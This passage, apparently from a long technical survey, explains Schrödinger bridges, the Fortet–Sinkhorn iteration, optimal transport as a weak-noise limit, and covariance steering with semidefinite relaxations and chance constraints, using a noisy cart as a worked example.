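The two functions also have values at intermediate times. The reference process carries $\hat\varphi$ forward from the start, just as it would carry a density. It carries $\varphi$ backward from the end, so that $\varphi(t,x)$ is the average of $\varphi(1,\cdot)$ over the places where an unsteered cart released from $x$ at time $t$ would finish. For the cart,

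$$\frac{\partial\hat\varphi}{\partial t} = \frac12\frac{\partial^2\hat\varphi}{\partial x^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial t} = -\frac12\frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial x^2}, \qquad \rho(t,x) = \varphi(t,x)\,\hat\varphi(t,x).$$

The product form caught Schrödinger's attention because the probability density in quantum mechanics is also a product of two functions, the wave function and its complex conjugate.

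The optimal control follows from $\varphi$ alone. Under the bridge, the probability of a small move from $x$ to $y$ is the reference probability multiplied by $\varphi(t+h,y)/\varphi(t,x)$. For small $h$ this ratio is about $1 + (y-x)\,\partial_x\log\varphi$, which favours moves towards larger $\varphi$. Averaging the displacement with this weight gives a mean of $h\,\partial_x\log\varphi$, so the control is

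$$u(t,x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log\varphi(t,x).$$

A conventional controller that minimized half the expected effort plus a terminal penalty of $-\log\varphi(1,x)$ would use this same policy. Solving the Schrödinger system therefore amounts to finding the terminal penalty that makes an ordinary optimal controller reach the target distribution.

The policy can be surprisingly simple. Suppose the cart starts at exactly zero and must have a final distribution with two equal peaks, each Gaussian with variance 1 m², centred 2 m to the left and 2 m to the right. The solution is

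$$u = 2\tanh(2x).$$

The controller does nothing when the cart is at zero. Once the noise has moved the cart to one side, the controller pushes it further that way, at no more than 2 m/s. Choosing left or right by coin toss at the start and then driving that way at a steady 2 m/s would produce the same final distribution with an effort of 4 m²/s. The bridge needs about 2.7 m²/s because the noise determines the side and the controller seldom pushes the other way.

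### The Fortet–Sinkhorn iteration

The two functions usually have no closed form, though they do when the system is linear and the start and end distributions are both Gaussian, as the next section shows. Without a closed form, the usual method is to update the functions in turn, since each depends on the other. Robert Fortet proved in 1940 that such a method converges for diffusing particles on a line. Deming and Stephan published a version for statistical tables in the same year, and Richard Sinkhorn proved convergence for a special class of matrices in 1964.

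The box with two halves shows the steps. The start distribution over the left and right halves is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and the target is $(0.75,\,0.25)$. The first round begins with the guess $\varphi(0) = (1,\,1)$.

1. Divide the start distribution by $\varphi(0)$. This gives $\hat\varphi(0) = (0.5,\,0.5)$.
2. Carry $\hat\varphi$ forward with the reference probabilities. The left entry is $0.5\times0.8 + 0.5\times0.4 = 0.6$ and the right entry is 0.4.
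3. Divide the target by the result. This gives $\varphi(1) = (0.75/0.6,\;0.25/0.4) = (1.25,\,0.625)$.
4. Carry $\varphi$ backward. The left entry is $0.8\times1.25 + 0.2\times0.625 = 1.125$ and the right entry is 0.875.

The second round starts by dividing the start distribution by this new $\varphi(0)$. At any stage, the current steered probability of a move is its reference probability times $\varphi(1)$ at the move's end, divided by $\varphi(0)$ at its start. After one round, for example, a particle on the left stays there with probability $0.8\times1.25/1.125 = 0.889$.

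| | $\varphi(1)$, left ÷ right | Left stays left | Right moves left | Share ending left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 60.0% |
| Round 1 | 2.000 | 0.889 | 0.571 | 73.0% |
| Round 2 | 2.217 | 0.899 | 0.596 | 74.8% |
| Round 3 | 2.246 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 75.0% |
| Exact solution | 2.250 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 75.0% |

The iteration converges because each cycle shrinks a distance that ignores overall scale. This distance, the Hilbert metric between two positive vectors $a$ and $b$, is the logarithm of the quotient of the largest and smallest ratios $a_i/b_i$. Steps 1 and 3 invert the ratios, which leaves the distance unchanged. Steps 2 and 4 average the entries with positive weights, which brings the ratios closer together. Chen and colleagues use a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff to show that each averaging step multiplies the distance by at most $\tanh(\Delta/4)$, where $\Delta$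 is the logarithm of the largest value of $g_{ij}g_{kl}/(g_{il}g_{kj})$.

In the box, that largest value is $0.8\times0.6/(0.2\times0.4) = 6$, and the factor is 0.42. Each round contains two averaging steps, so it shrinks the error to at most 18% of its previous size. In the table, the error shrinks to about 12%.

The proof requires every entry of the matrix to be positive, so the reference process must be able to get from any cell to any other. If some moves are extremely rare, the factor is close to 1 and the proof guarantees only very slow progress. Continuous distributions are harder because densities can come arbitrarily close to zero, and a proof by Chen and colleagues using this metric assumes that both end distributions occupy bounded regions. The size of the grid is also an obstacle in high dimensions, but neural bridge solvers, covered in a later section, avoid the grid.

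### Optimal transport as the limit of weak noise

Suppose the noise has variance $\varepsilon$ per second instead of 1, so that $dx = u\,dt + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,dw$. The best pairing then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{|x-y|^2}{2} + \varepsilon\int\!\!\int \pi(x,y)\log\pi(x,y)\,dx\,dy.$$

The first term favours short journeys. The second is the negative of the entropy and favours pairings that spread each starting point over many end points. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, only the first term remains, and the problem becomes *optimal transport*, which goes back to Gaspard Monge's 1781 memoir on moving earth to build embankments. Its minimum is half the squared Wasserstein distance from the previous section. Each unit of mass then travels in a straight line at constant speed instead of along a random path.

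For the cart with a target standard deviation of 50 cm, the change is quick:

| Noise variance per second (m²) | Least effort (m²/s) | Correlation of start and end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Without noise, each cart moves to half its starting distance from zero. More than four fifths of the effort at full noise therefore comes from the noise.

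Optimal transport is hard to compute and can have several solutions, while the bridge is unique and the iteration above can find it. Many people therefore now solve transport problems by adding a little artificial noise. Léonard describes the conditions under which the bridges converge to a transport solution as the noise vanishes. However, the iteration slows down when the noise is weak, because distant moves become extremely rare and the convergence guarantee weakens.

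A car cannot move sideways, so it cannot follow every straight line. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the squared distance with the least energy the system needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under its own dynamics. For linear systems with Gaussian start and target distributions, they prove that the bridges converge to the solution of this modified transport problem, even when the system has fewer controls than state variables.

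### Nonlinear systems and costs along the way

The argument from Girsanov's theorem ties the effort to the square of the control, and it requires the control to enter the dynamics linearly. Ito and Kashima (2026), in *Control Realization of Schrödinger Bridges over Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, do without both restrictions by putting the randomness in the controller. Their system has no noise of its own. Its next state is $x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k)$, where $f_k$ can be nonlinear, and the controller draws $u_k$ from a distribution $\pi_k$ that depends on the state. The cost is

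$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big(q_k(x_k) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,r_k)\Big), \qquad r_k(u) \propto e^{-\ell_k(u)}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the state cost and $\ell_k$ the input cost, which need not be quadratic. Up to a constant, the KL term equals the average input cost minus the entropy of the controller's input distribution, so the objective favors more random inputs. Reinforcement learning uses the same entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

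Ito and Kashima prove that if at least one policy reaches the target at finite cost, the optimal policy produces a Schrödinger bridge. The bridge's reference process is the motion under the best policy for the same costs without a target. The result allows end distributions of almost any shape and limits on the input, and the optimal policy depends only on the current state and time. However, the result does not account for gusts or other disturbances. On a real vehicle, the controller's deliberate randomness would add to these disturbances, which is hard to justify near people.

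The state cost can be interpreted as *killing*, the removal of probability mass. Suppose particles move with random inputs drawn from $r_k$, and at each step a particle at $x$ survives with probability $e^{-q_k(x)}$ and otherwise disappears. The optimal policy yields the least change from the behaviour of the survivors. Killing is used only to construct a reference process that already avoids high-cost states, and it removes nothing from the controlled system.

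In a numerical example, Ito and Kashima steer the system $x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.25\sin x_k + u_k$ from one two-peaked distribution to another in ten steps. States near zero are penalized at steps 2, 3 and 4. The penalty's maximum value is 4, where a particle survives with probability $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. Without steering, 3.76% of the particles survive all ten steps. The steered density moves away from zero while the penalty applies and towards the target afterwards.

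The same kind of cost could keep the cart away from its wall. A finite cost only discourages contact, and its size is another weight the designer has to guess. An infinite cost beyond the wall removes every path that touches it, but the control needed grows as the reciprocal of the distance to the wall. At 10 cm from the wall the controller commands about 10 m/s away from it, and at 1 cm about 100 m/s. Any real motor would saturate, so the cart would no longer be guaranteed to avoid the wall.

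Ito and Kashima also show that a target can be reachable but have infinite expected cost. Their one-step example is $x_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan u_0$, with an input cost of $u^2/2$ and a uniform target on the interval from 0 to 1. Each point in that interval can be reached with some input, but only Cauchy-distributed inputs produce the uniform distribution, and the Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that the average of $u^2$ is infinite. The target puts too much probability near 0 and 1, which the system can only approach with very large inputs.

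The cost can be finite exactly when some pairing of starts and ends has finite divergence from the reference. This is awkward to check directly, so Ito and Kashima give a sufficient condition for cases where the starting and target distributions both occupy bounded regions and the target has a bounded density. Roughly, a sizeable family of input sequences must lead from each start to each end without approaching the input limits. For a linear system without input limits, controllability within the time allowed is enough.

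### What the least change is worth for safety

A Schrödinger bridge changes the reference process only as much as needed to reach the target distribution. If the reference process already ends in that distribution, the control is zero. This is attractive when the reference process describes a well-understood machine, because departures from its familiar behaviour can lead to untested conditions.

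A small divergence is nevertheless a weak promise about rare events. Suppose an accident has probability $r$ under the reference and $p$ under the steered process. Reducing the description of a run to "accident" or "no accident" cannot increase the KL divergence, so

$$p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

With the cart's divergence of 0.7, this inequality allows the probability of an accident to rise from one in a thousand to about 17%. The actual increase may be far smaller, or there may be none, but the divergence alone does not rule out an increase this large.

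Avoiding a rare accident, on the other hand, requires little change. If the accident has probability $r$ under the reference, conditioning on it not happening gives a process whose divergence from the reference is only $-\log(1-r)$, or about 0.001 when $r$ is one in a thousand. Staying close to the reference is therefore compatible with strict safety limits, provided that the designer states them and the motor can enforce them.

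A more serious problem is that the bridge preserves the reference's behaviour between the two ends. Chen and colleagues prove for networks that steering doesn't change the relative probabilities of paths with the same start and end. They discuss this in the context of routing, but it matters for safety too. Suppose the cart's wall is 1 m to the right of zero. Of the unsteered runs that start at zero and finish there a second later, 13.5% reach the wall's position in between. The figure is the same for the bridge, whatever its target distribution. Steering towards a narrow target changes how often the cart finishes at zero, but it doesn't make the runs that start and finish there any less likely to hit the wall.

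The designer can choose a better reference of the form $dx = f(t,x)\,dt + dw$, where $f$ may already include a tested controller that keeps the system away from the wall. The bridge then changes that controller only as much as needed to meet the new target. Chen and colleagues describe a similar use in transport planning, where a planner corrects an existing plan after supply and demand have changed. KL penalties used to train policies follow the same reasoning, and a later section examines them.

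Even a good reference can be wrong for a new situation. Although a bridge can make rare behaviour common, it cannot add behaviour that has zero probability under the reference, because the divergence would then be infinite. If the reference inputs for a car never include full braking, no bridge built on them will brake fully, even with a person in the road.

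## Exact solutions for linear systems and Gaussian distributions

When the system is linear and the start and target distributions are Gaussian, the functions $\varphi$ and $\hat\varphi$ of the Schrödinger bridge also have a Gaussian form, so a pair of matrices describes them and a formula gives the solution without iteration. Control engineers came to this result from three decades of work on the covariances that feedback can maintain.

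### From holding a covariance to reaching one

In 1985, Hotz and Skelton posed the covariance assignment problem, which is to find all feedback gains that keep the covariance of a noisy linear system at a specified value indefinitely. Rapakoulias and Tsiotras, in *Discrete-time Optimal Covariance Steering via Semidefinite Programming*, credit them with a formula for these gains in both continuous and discrete time.

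Many feedback gains can hold the same covariance. For a cart that moves on a flat table, with a motor and independent noise in each direction, the policy $u = -x/2$ holds the variance at 1 m² in each direction. A policy that also pushes the cart sideways, so that it circles the centre as it returns, holds the same covariance but uses more effort. In 1997, Grigoriadis and Skelton derived the gain that needs the least effort.

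Covariance assignment does not set a time by which the system must reach the target covariance, but a landing or a hand-over needs one. The 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues added this fixed final time for controllable systems, and its method is easiest to follow in the cart example.

### The cart from 1 m² to 0.25 m²

Suppose the cart's variance must fall from 1 m² to 0.25 m² in one second with the least effort. The derivation adds to the effort a quantity that no policy can change. Take any smooth function $\Pi(t)$. Every policy that meets the requirement starts with variance 1 and ends with variance 0.25, so the mean of $\Pi(1)x(1)^2 - \Pi(0)x(0)^2$ is always $0.25\,\Pi(1) - \Pi(0)$. Itô's rule, the version of the chain rule that applies to noisy processes, turns the same quantity into an integral:

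$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^1 \big(\dot\Pi x^2 + 2\Pi x u + \Pi\big)\,dt.$$

If $\Pi$ satisfies $\dot\Pi = \Pi^2$, adding this to the effort $\mathbb{E}\int u^2\,dt$ completes a square:

$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^1 (u + \Pi x)^2\,dt + \int_0^1 \Pi\,dt.$$

The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is zero when $u = -\Pi x$. If this policy produces the required final variance, no other policy, linear or nonlinear, can do better.

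The non-zero solutions of $\dot\Pi = \Pi^2$ are $\Pi = 1/(c-t)$, and they lead to a final variance of $(c-1)(2c-1)/c^2$. Setting this equal to 0.25 gives $c = 1.261$ or $c = 0.453$. With $c = 0.453$ the gain would become infinite before half a second had passed, so the answer is

$$u = -\frac{x}{1.261 - t}.$$

| Time (s) | Gain (per second) | Variance (m²) | Mean of $u^2$ (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
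| 0 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 0.75 | 1.96 | 0.47 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 3.83 | 0.25 | 3.66 |

The total effort is 1.41 m²/s. A constant gain of 2.10 reaches the same final variance with an effort of 1.83 m²/s, 30% more. Its effort is greatest at the start, when it removes spread that the noise then partly restores.

Waiting saves effort but leaves the cart's position widely spread for most of the one-second run. Halfway through, the standard deviation is still 0.82 m, against a target of 0.5 m. If the cart must stay clear of the wall during the run as well as at the end, the designer needs separate limits along the path, which the next section describes.

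An ordinary regulator that minimizes $\mathbb{E}\big[\int_0^1 u^2\,dt + 3.83\,x(1)^2\big]$ produces the same policy, because its gain satisfies the same equation, $\dot\Pi = \Pi^2$, and ends at the final weight of 3.83. If the noise variance is four times as large, the same target requires a final weight of 15.2.

### The general equations

With several state variables, $\Pi$ becomes a symmetric matrix that satisfies a Riccati equation,

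$$\dot\Pi = -A^{\mathsf T}\Pi - \Pi A + \Pi B B^{\mathsf T}\Pi,$$

and the policy is $u = -B^{\mathsf T}\Pi x$, with $x$ measured from the mean. In the LQG problem the terminal cost fixes $\Pi$ at the deadline. Here $\Pi$ is unknown at both ends, and the designer knows the covariance at both ends instead.

Chen and colleagues get round this by working with inverses. Let $\Lambda = \Pi^{-1}$, and define a companion matrix $\hat\Lambda$ by $\Sigma^{-1} = \Lambda^{-1} + \hat\Lambda^{-1}$. Both then satisfy linear equations,

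$$\dot\Lambda = A\Lambda + \Lambda A^{\mathsf T} - BB^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \dot{\hat\Lambda} = A\hat\Lambda + \hat\Lambda A^{\mathsf T} + BB^{\mathsf T},$$

with the boundary conditions

$$\Sigma_0^{-1} = \Lambda(0)^{-1} + \hat\Lambda(0)^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma_T^{-1} = \Lambda(T)^{-1} + \hat\Lambda(T)^{-1}.$$

These equations are the Schrödinger system in Gaussian form. The function $\varphi$ is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12 x^{\mathsf T}\Lambda^{-1}x)$ and $\hat\varphi$ to $\exp(-\tfrac12 x^{\mathsf T}\hat\Lambda^{-1}x)$. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the inverse covariance is $\Lambda^{-1} + \hat\Lambda^{-1}$. For the cart, $\Lambda = 1.261 - t$ and $\hat\Lambda = 4.828 + t$.

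The two equations interact only through the boundary conditions, and this makes a closed form possible. For constant $A$ and $B$, let

$$G = \int_0^T e^{-A\tau}BB^{\mathsf T}e^{-A^{\mathsf T}\tau}\,d\tau,$$

a matrix that measures how strongly the control can act in each direction within the time allowed. It is invertible exactly when the system is controllable. Rescale the two covariances to $S_0 = G^{-1/2}\Sigma_0G^{-1/2}$ and $S_T = G^{-1/2}e^{-AT}\Sigma_Te^{-A^{\mathsf T}T}G^{-1/2}$. Then

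$$\Lambda(0) = G^{1/2}S_0^{1/2}\Big(S_0 + \tfrac12 I - \big(S_0^{1/2}S_TS_0^{1/2} + \tfrac14 I\big)^{1/2}\Big)^{-1}S_0^{1/2}G^{1/2}.$$

For the cart, $G = 1$ and the formula reduces to $1/(1.5 - \sqrt{0.5}) = 1.261$. A plus sign before the square root gives the rejected value of 0.453. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the plus sign always makes the gain infinite before the deadline and the minus sign never does. If the uncontrolled system already meets the target, the large bracket has no inverse, but then $\Pi$ is zero and no control is needed.

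One example is an electrical circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. Thermal noise in the resistor keeps the current and voltage fluctuating, each with a variance of ½ in the paper's units. The controller applies a voltage that reduces both variances to 1/16 within one unit of time. Since thermal variance is proportional to absolute temperature, this is equivalent to cooling the circuit to an eighth of its original temperature, at least for a moment.

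In a third paper, Chen and colleagues extended the framework to costs that also penalize the state along the trajectory. *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering* (2026) generalizes the theory to the average of an exponential of the usual quadratic cost, which can give high-cost runs more weight.

### A target that is too wide

Now set the cart's target variance to 4 m². Without control it would reach only 2 m², so an exact match requires the controller to add spread. The least-effort policy is

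$$u = \frac{x}{1.781 + t},$$

which pushes the cart away from zero. It spends an effort of 0.43 m²/s on raising the probability of finishing more than 3 m to the right from 1.7% to 6.7%. The equivalent regulator has a final weight of −0.36, so it is rewarded for ending far from zero.

Chen and colleagues point out that with several state variables, $\Pi$ at the deadline can be positive in some directions and negative in others. A controller may then reduce the spread in one direction while increasing it in another, which a designer who looks only at the total spread could miss.

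An upper bound on the final covariance avoids this. If the cart's variance only has to be at most 4 m², the best policy is to do nothing. More generally, the bound's Lagrange multiplier serves as the final weight. Because the bound is an inequality, its multiplier cannot be negative in any direction, so the objective never rewards spread at the deadline.

### When noise and control use different channels

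So far, noise and control have both entered through $B$. In the second part of their work, Chen and colleagues let the noise enter through a different matrix, $B_1$. The argument by completing the square survives, because the noise affects only the term that no policy can change. The policy $u = -B^{\mathsf T}\Pi x$ is still optimal if it reaches the target, but finding the right $\Pi$ is much harder. With $H = \Sigma^{-1} - \Pi$, the companion equation becomes

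$$\dot H = -A^{\mathsf T}H - HA - HBB^{\mathsf T}H + (\Pi + H)(BB^{\mathsf T} - B_1B_1^{\mathsf T})(\Pi + H).$$

When $B = B_1$, the last term vanishes. Otherwise, $\Pi$ and $H$ influence each other at every instant, and the closed form no longer applies. Chen and colleagues found that updating the two in turn appears to be unstable. They could not prove that the equations have a solution, or even that a least-effort policy exists.

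Chen, Georgiou and Pavon claimed a proof that if the system is controllable, some policy always reaches the target, regardless of which directions the noise acts in. More than a decade later, Fengjiao Liu and Panagiotis Tsiotras found a gap in it. The proof built up the covariance path one state variable at a time, and it assumed without justification that each stage had a control with the prescribed values at the start and the deadline. *Addendum to "Optimal Steering of a Linear Stochastic System"* (Chen, Georgiou and Pavon, 2026) supplies the missing step, so the theorem holds.

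The addendum also contains a shorter argument, based on a result by Abdelgalil and Georgiou for systems without noise. The controller leaves the system alone until just before the deadline, so that the noise can add only a small covariance $\Gamma$ in the time that remains. It then steers the system as if there were no noise, aiming for $\Sigma_T - \Gamma$ instead of $\Sigma_T$, and the noise adds the remaining $\Gamma$. This shows which covariances feedback can reach, but the method is impractical because squeezing the manoeuvre into a short interval may require enormous commands.

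An example from the second paper has noise that displaces a particle directly, while the control acts only on its velocity:

$$dx = v\,dt + dw, \qquad dv = u\,dt.$$

The noise adds 1 to the variance of position every second. This variance stays constant only if position and velocity have a covariance of −½, which means that particles on the right are moving left on average. Chen and colleagues start with a variance of 2 in both position and velocity and no correlation. In one second, they steer the system to a position variance of 1, a velocity variance of ½ and the required covariance. The constant policy $u = -x - v$ then maintains these values.

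They computed the policy for the first second by rewriting the problem as a convex program instead of solving the coupled equations. Most covariance steering in discrete time now uses the same idea, but with an extra difficulty.

### Semidefinite programs and an exact relaxation

A *convex program* minimizes a bowl-shaped cost over a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Any local minimum is then also global, so a solver cannot get stuck at a worse one. A *semidefinite program* is a convex program whose unknowns can include matrices. Its cost and equations are linear, and certain matrices $M$ must be positive semidefinite, meaning that $z^{\mathsf T}Mz \ge 0$ for every vector $z$. Every covariance matrix has this property.

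Covariance steering in its original form is not convex, because the discrete-time covariance equation contains the product $K\Sigma K^{\mathsf T}$ of unknowns. The remedy is to *lift* the problem, making the covariance $\Sigma_k$ at every step an unknown in its own right, along with two further matrices. One is $U_k = K_k\Sigma_k$, the covariance between control and state. The other is $Y_k$, the covariance of the control itself. The dynamics then become linear:

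$$\Sigma_{k+1} = A\Sigma_kA^{\mathsf T} + BU_kA^{\mathsf T} + AU_k^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T} + BY_kB^{\mathsf T} + DD^{\mathsf T}.$$

So does the cost, which is the sum over all steps of $\operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma_k) + \operatorname{tr}(RY_k)$. All the difficulty has moved into the relation between the new unknowns, $Y_k = U_k\Sigma_k^{-1}U_k^{\mathsf T}$. This equation is not convex, but the inequality $Y_k \succeq U_k\Sigma_k^{-1}U_k^{\mathsf T}$ is, because it holds exactly when

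$$\begin{pmatrix}Y_k & U_k\\ U_k^{\mathsf T} & \Sigma_k\end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

Replacing the equation with the inequality is a *relaxation*. It enlarges the set of permitted solutions, so the solver might return one that violates the original equation. The relaxation is *exact*, or lossless, if the optimal solution always satisfies the original equation.

Liu and colleagues show that the extra solutions, in which the matrix $Y_k$ is larger than necessary, correspond to controllers that add random noise to the feedback command. In continuous time, $Y$ appears only in the cost, so making it larger has no benefit. In discrete time, $Y_k$ also enters the covariance equation, so a larger $Y_k$ might help reach a wide target by adding spread.

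A single step of the cart shows that random commands still take more control effort than feedback. Let $x_1 = x_0 + u + w$, with $x_0$ and $w$ both of variance 1 m², and let the target variance be 4 m². Random commands must add the missing 2 m², which requires a control effort of $\mathbb{E}\,u^2 = 2$. The feedback $u = 0.73\,x_0$ reaches the same variance with an effort of 0.54. It needs less effort because a push proportional to the existing deviation always adds to it, whereas a random push cancels the deviation as often as it adds to it. If the target is narrower than the uncontrolled distribution, random commands move the variance further from the target.

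The proof by Liu and colleagues uses Lagrange multipliers, which act as prices. With one state variable and one control, let $m$ be the price of the inequality, $\lambda$ the price of the covariance equation, and $a$, $b$ and $r$ the scalar versions of $A$, $B$ and $R$. At the optimum,

$$m\,\frac{U}{\Sigma} = -ab\lambda, \qquad r = m - b^2\lambda.$$

If the inequality had slack, its Lagrange multiplier $m$ would be zero. The first equation would then give $b\lambda = 0$, because $a$ is not zero, and the second would give $r = 0$. But $r$, the weight on control effort, is positive, so there can be no slack. For matrices, the two conditions combine into $R = M(I + U\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}B)$, where $M$ is the matrix of multipliers. Slack would make the determinants of $M$ and therefore $R$ zero, which is again impossible. The proof needs $A$ to be invertible, a mild assumption for a physical system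 sampled at short intervals.

Rapakoulias and Tsiotras prove that the relaxation remains exact when the final covariance has only an upper bound, and also under linearized versions of the probability limits in the next section.

The relaxation does not stay exact in every extension. *Robust Spacecraft Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (2026) penalizes feedback by the largest eigenvalue of $Y_k$, so randomness in other directions could go unpenalized. The paper therefore adds a small penalty on the trace of $Y_k$. *Covariance Steering of Discrete-Time Markov Jump Linear Systems with Multiplicative Noise* (2026) treats systems that switch randomly between several modes, with noise whose strength depends on the state or control. Its relaxation is lossless over a class of policies that includes a random term. The paper shows that linear feedback alone suffices without multiplicative noise. The same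 relaxation is no longer exact in *Data-Driven Covariance Steering with Output Feedback*, where the model is unknown and the controller observes only part of the state.

### Existence, problem size and speed

Liu and colleagues also answer, for discrete time, the question that the second continuous-time paper left open. Noise and control may use different channels, and a unique optimal policy exists if $A$ is invertible and three other conditions hold. The system must be controllable over the time allowed, the target covariance must exceed the covariance that the last noise term adds, and every earlier disturbance must push the state only in directions that the remaining commands can correct. The optimal policy may have no closed form, even when the noise and control channels coincide.

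The policy can be computed with Newton's method, which searches for the unknown starting value of the Riccati equation, or with a semidefinite program, which finds the covariances and gains directly. Both gave identical answers on a system with two state variables and 30 steps. Newton's method was very sensitive to its initial guess and performed poorly on larger systems and longer horizons, so the semidefinite program is the practical choice.

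Earlier discrete-time methods stacked all the time steps into one long vector and let each command depend on the history of the run. The number of unknowns can then grow with the square of the number of steps. Okamoto and Tsiotras reduced it in 2019 to one gain matrix per step, although the covariance constraint still involved the whole stacked vector. Rapakoulias and Tsiotras compared both approaches with the semidefinite program on randomly generated systems with eight state variables and four controls:

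| Steps | Stacked, 2018 method by Bakolas | Stacked, one gain matrix per step | Semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 640 unknowns, 3.6 s | 256 unknowns, 0.12 s | 848 unknowns, 0.04 s |
| 16 | 2,306 unknowns, 77 s | 512 unknowns, 0.70 s | 1,744 unknowns, 0.08 s |
| 64 | 33,792 unknowns, out of memory | 2,048 unknowns, 19 s | 7,120 unknowns, 0.36 s |
| 256 | 528,384 unknowns, out of memory | 8,129 unknowns, out of memory | 28,624 unknowns, 1.6 s |

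The semidefinite program has more than three times as many unknowns as the version with one gain matrix per step, but it is faster because solvers handle many small matrix inequalities far better than one large one. It imposes a small inequality at each step, whereas the stacked methods impose a single large one, with 528 rows and columns at 64 steps.

Adding state variables increases the solution time more than adding steps does. With 32 steps, the solution time rises from 0.18 s for eight state variables to 2.6 s for 16 and 152 s for 32. A controller that must replan several times a second could therefore use the method on a vehicle model of modest size, but not on one with dozens of state variables.

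### Small variances and square roots

A relaxation that is exact in theory can still fail numerically. *Square Root-Factorized Covariance Steering* (Kumagai and Oguri, 2026) describes spacecraft whose average path spans tens of thousands of kilometres while the uncertainty in position is a few kilometres. Covariances make this difference in scale worse because they square the units.

The test case is an orbital rendezvous. The chaser starts about 3 km from its target with standard deviations of 100 m in position and 1 m/s in velocity, and must reduce both standard deviations to a tenth of their initial values in 14 steps of 30 seconds. In kilometres and seconds, the variances range from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-8}$, a factor of a million, while the standard deviations differ by a factor of only a thousand. Other units would narrow the gap between position and velocity, but the variances would still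 have to fall by a factor of 100 during the manoeuvre.

The commercial solver MOSEK stopped with the status "unknown" when applied to the semidefinite program for this problem. The covariances it returned clearly violated the covariance equation, so the gains would not have produced the predicted spread. This failure is dangerous because the output still looks like a plan that meets its target, but it is easy to detect. Substituting the gains back into the covariance equation takes almost no time and gives the spread they would produce under the model. Other cost functions, including the standard quadratic one, also led to numerical trouble.

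Kumagai and Oguri avoid the squared quantities by optimizing a square root of the covariance. They use the *Cholesky factor*, the lower-triangular matrix $S$ with positive diagonal entries for which $SS^{\mathsf T} = \Sigma$. With one state variable, $S$ is simply the standard deviation, and it evolves as

$$s_{k+1} = \sqrt{(a + bK_k)^2s_k^2 + d^2},$$

where $d$ is the strength of the noise. With several variables, a standard matrix factorization called the QR decomposition does the job of this square root. Engineers on the Apollo programme met the same problem in the 1960s, when the ordinary Kalman filter proved numerically unstable. A square-root version achieved the same accuracy with half as many bits, and the Apollo guidance computer used it.

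However, the change of variables makes the covariance equation nonconvex. The algorithm therefore linearizes it around the current guess, solves the resulting convex program, and repeats from the new solution until the original equation holds to the required accuracy. Such a procedure normally guarantees only a local optimum. Kumagai and Oguri prove that the optimum is global for the standard quadratic cost without probability limits, because each covariance matrix has exactly one Cholesky factor and the change of variables creates no new local minima.

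The square-root method solved the rendezvous problem in 42 iterations and 5 seconds on a laptop, and 1,000 simulated runs stayed within the predicted three-standard-deviation bounds. On a better-scaled problem with six state variables and 10 to 160 steps, it reached the same cost as the semidefinite program but took longer. The semidefinite program is therefore the better first choice when the variances are of similar size, and the square-root method is a fallback for problems like the rendezvous.

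## Limiting the probability of a violation

The least-effort policy from the previous section leaves the cart's position widely spread for most of the run, and its target distribution does not account for the wall. A chance constraint does so by limiting the probability that the cart ends up beyond the wall to at most $\varepsilon$.

Operations researchers have studied chance constraints since the 1950s, starting with Abraham Charnes and William Cooper. In *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022) count problems with these constraints among the hardest in optimization, because the set of decisions that satisfy a chance constraint is usually not convex and the probability can be difficult to evaluate. Assuming a Gaussian state and a flat boundary avoids both difficulties, which is why most work on covariance steering starts with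 these assumptions.

### The margin in front of a flat wall

For a flat boundary, the permitted states satisfy $a^{\mathsf T}x \le b$, where the vector $a$ points towards the boundary and $b$ sets the boundary's position. For the cart, $a = 1$ and $b$ is the distance from zero to the wall.

If $x$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the single number $a^{\mathsf T}x$ is Gaussian too, with mean $a^{\mathsf T}\mu$ and variance $a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma a$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

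$$\mathbb P(a^{\mathsf T}x \le b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b - a^{\mathsf T}\mu}{\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma a}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most $z$. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, this probability is at least $1-\varepsilon$ exactly when

$$a^{\mathsf T}\mu + \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma a} \;\le\; b.$$

The mean must therefore stay at least a fixed number of standard deviations short of the wall, which is 2.33 for a 1% limit. The cart's mean position must be 1.16 m from the wall if its variance is 0.25 m², and 3.29 m if the variance reaches 2 m² without control.

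With a variance of 0.25 m², tightening the limit on the probability of a violation from 1% to one in a million lengthens the margin only from 1.16 m to 2.38 m. The increase is this small because Gaussian tails fall off quickly, but the tails of real noise may not, as a later section discusses.

### Why the mean and the spread need a joint plan

Without a chance constraint, the designer can compute the schedule $v$ and the gain $K$ separately. Adding one makes this impossible, as Okamoto, Goldshtein and Tsiotras showed in *Optimal Covariance Control for Stochastic Systems Under Chance Constraints*. The cost still splits into a part for each, but the margin rule depends on both. Earlier planners avoided the issue by assuming the covariance in advance. The margin is then a known number, and the planner treats the wall as closer by that amount.

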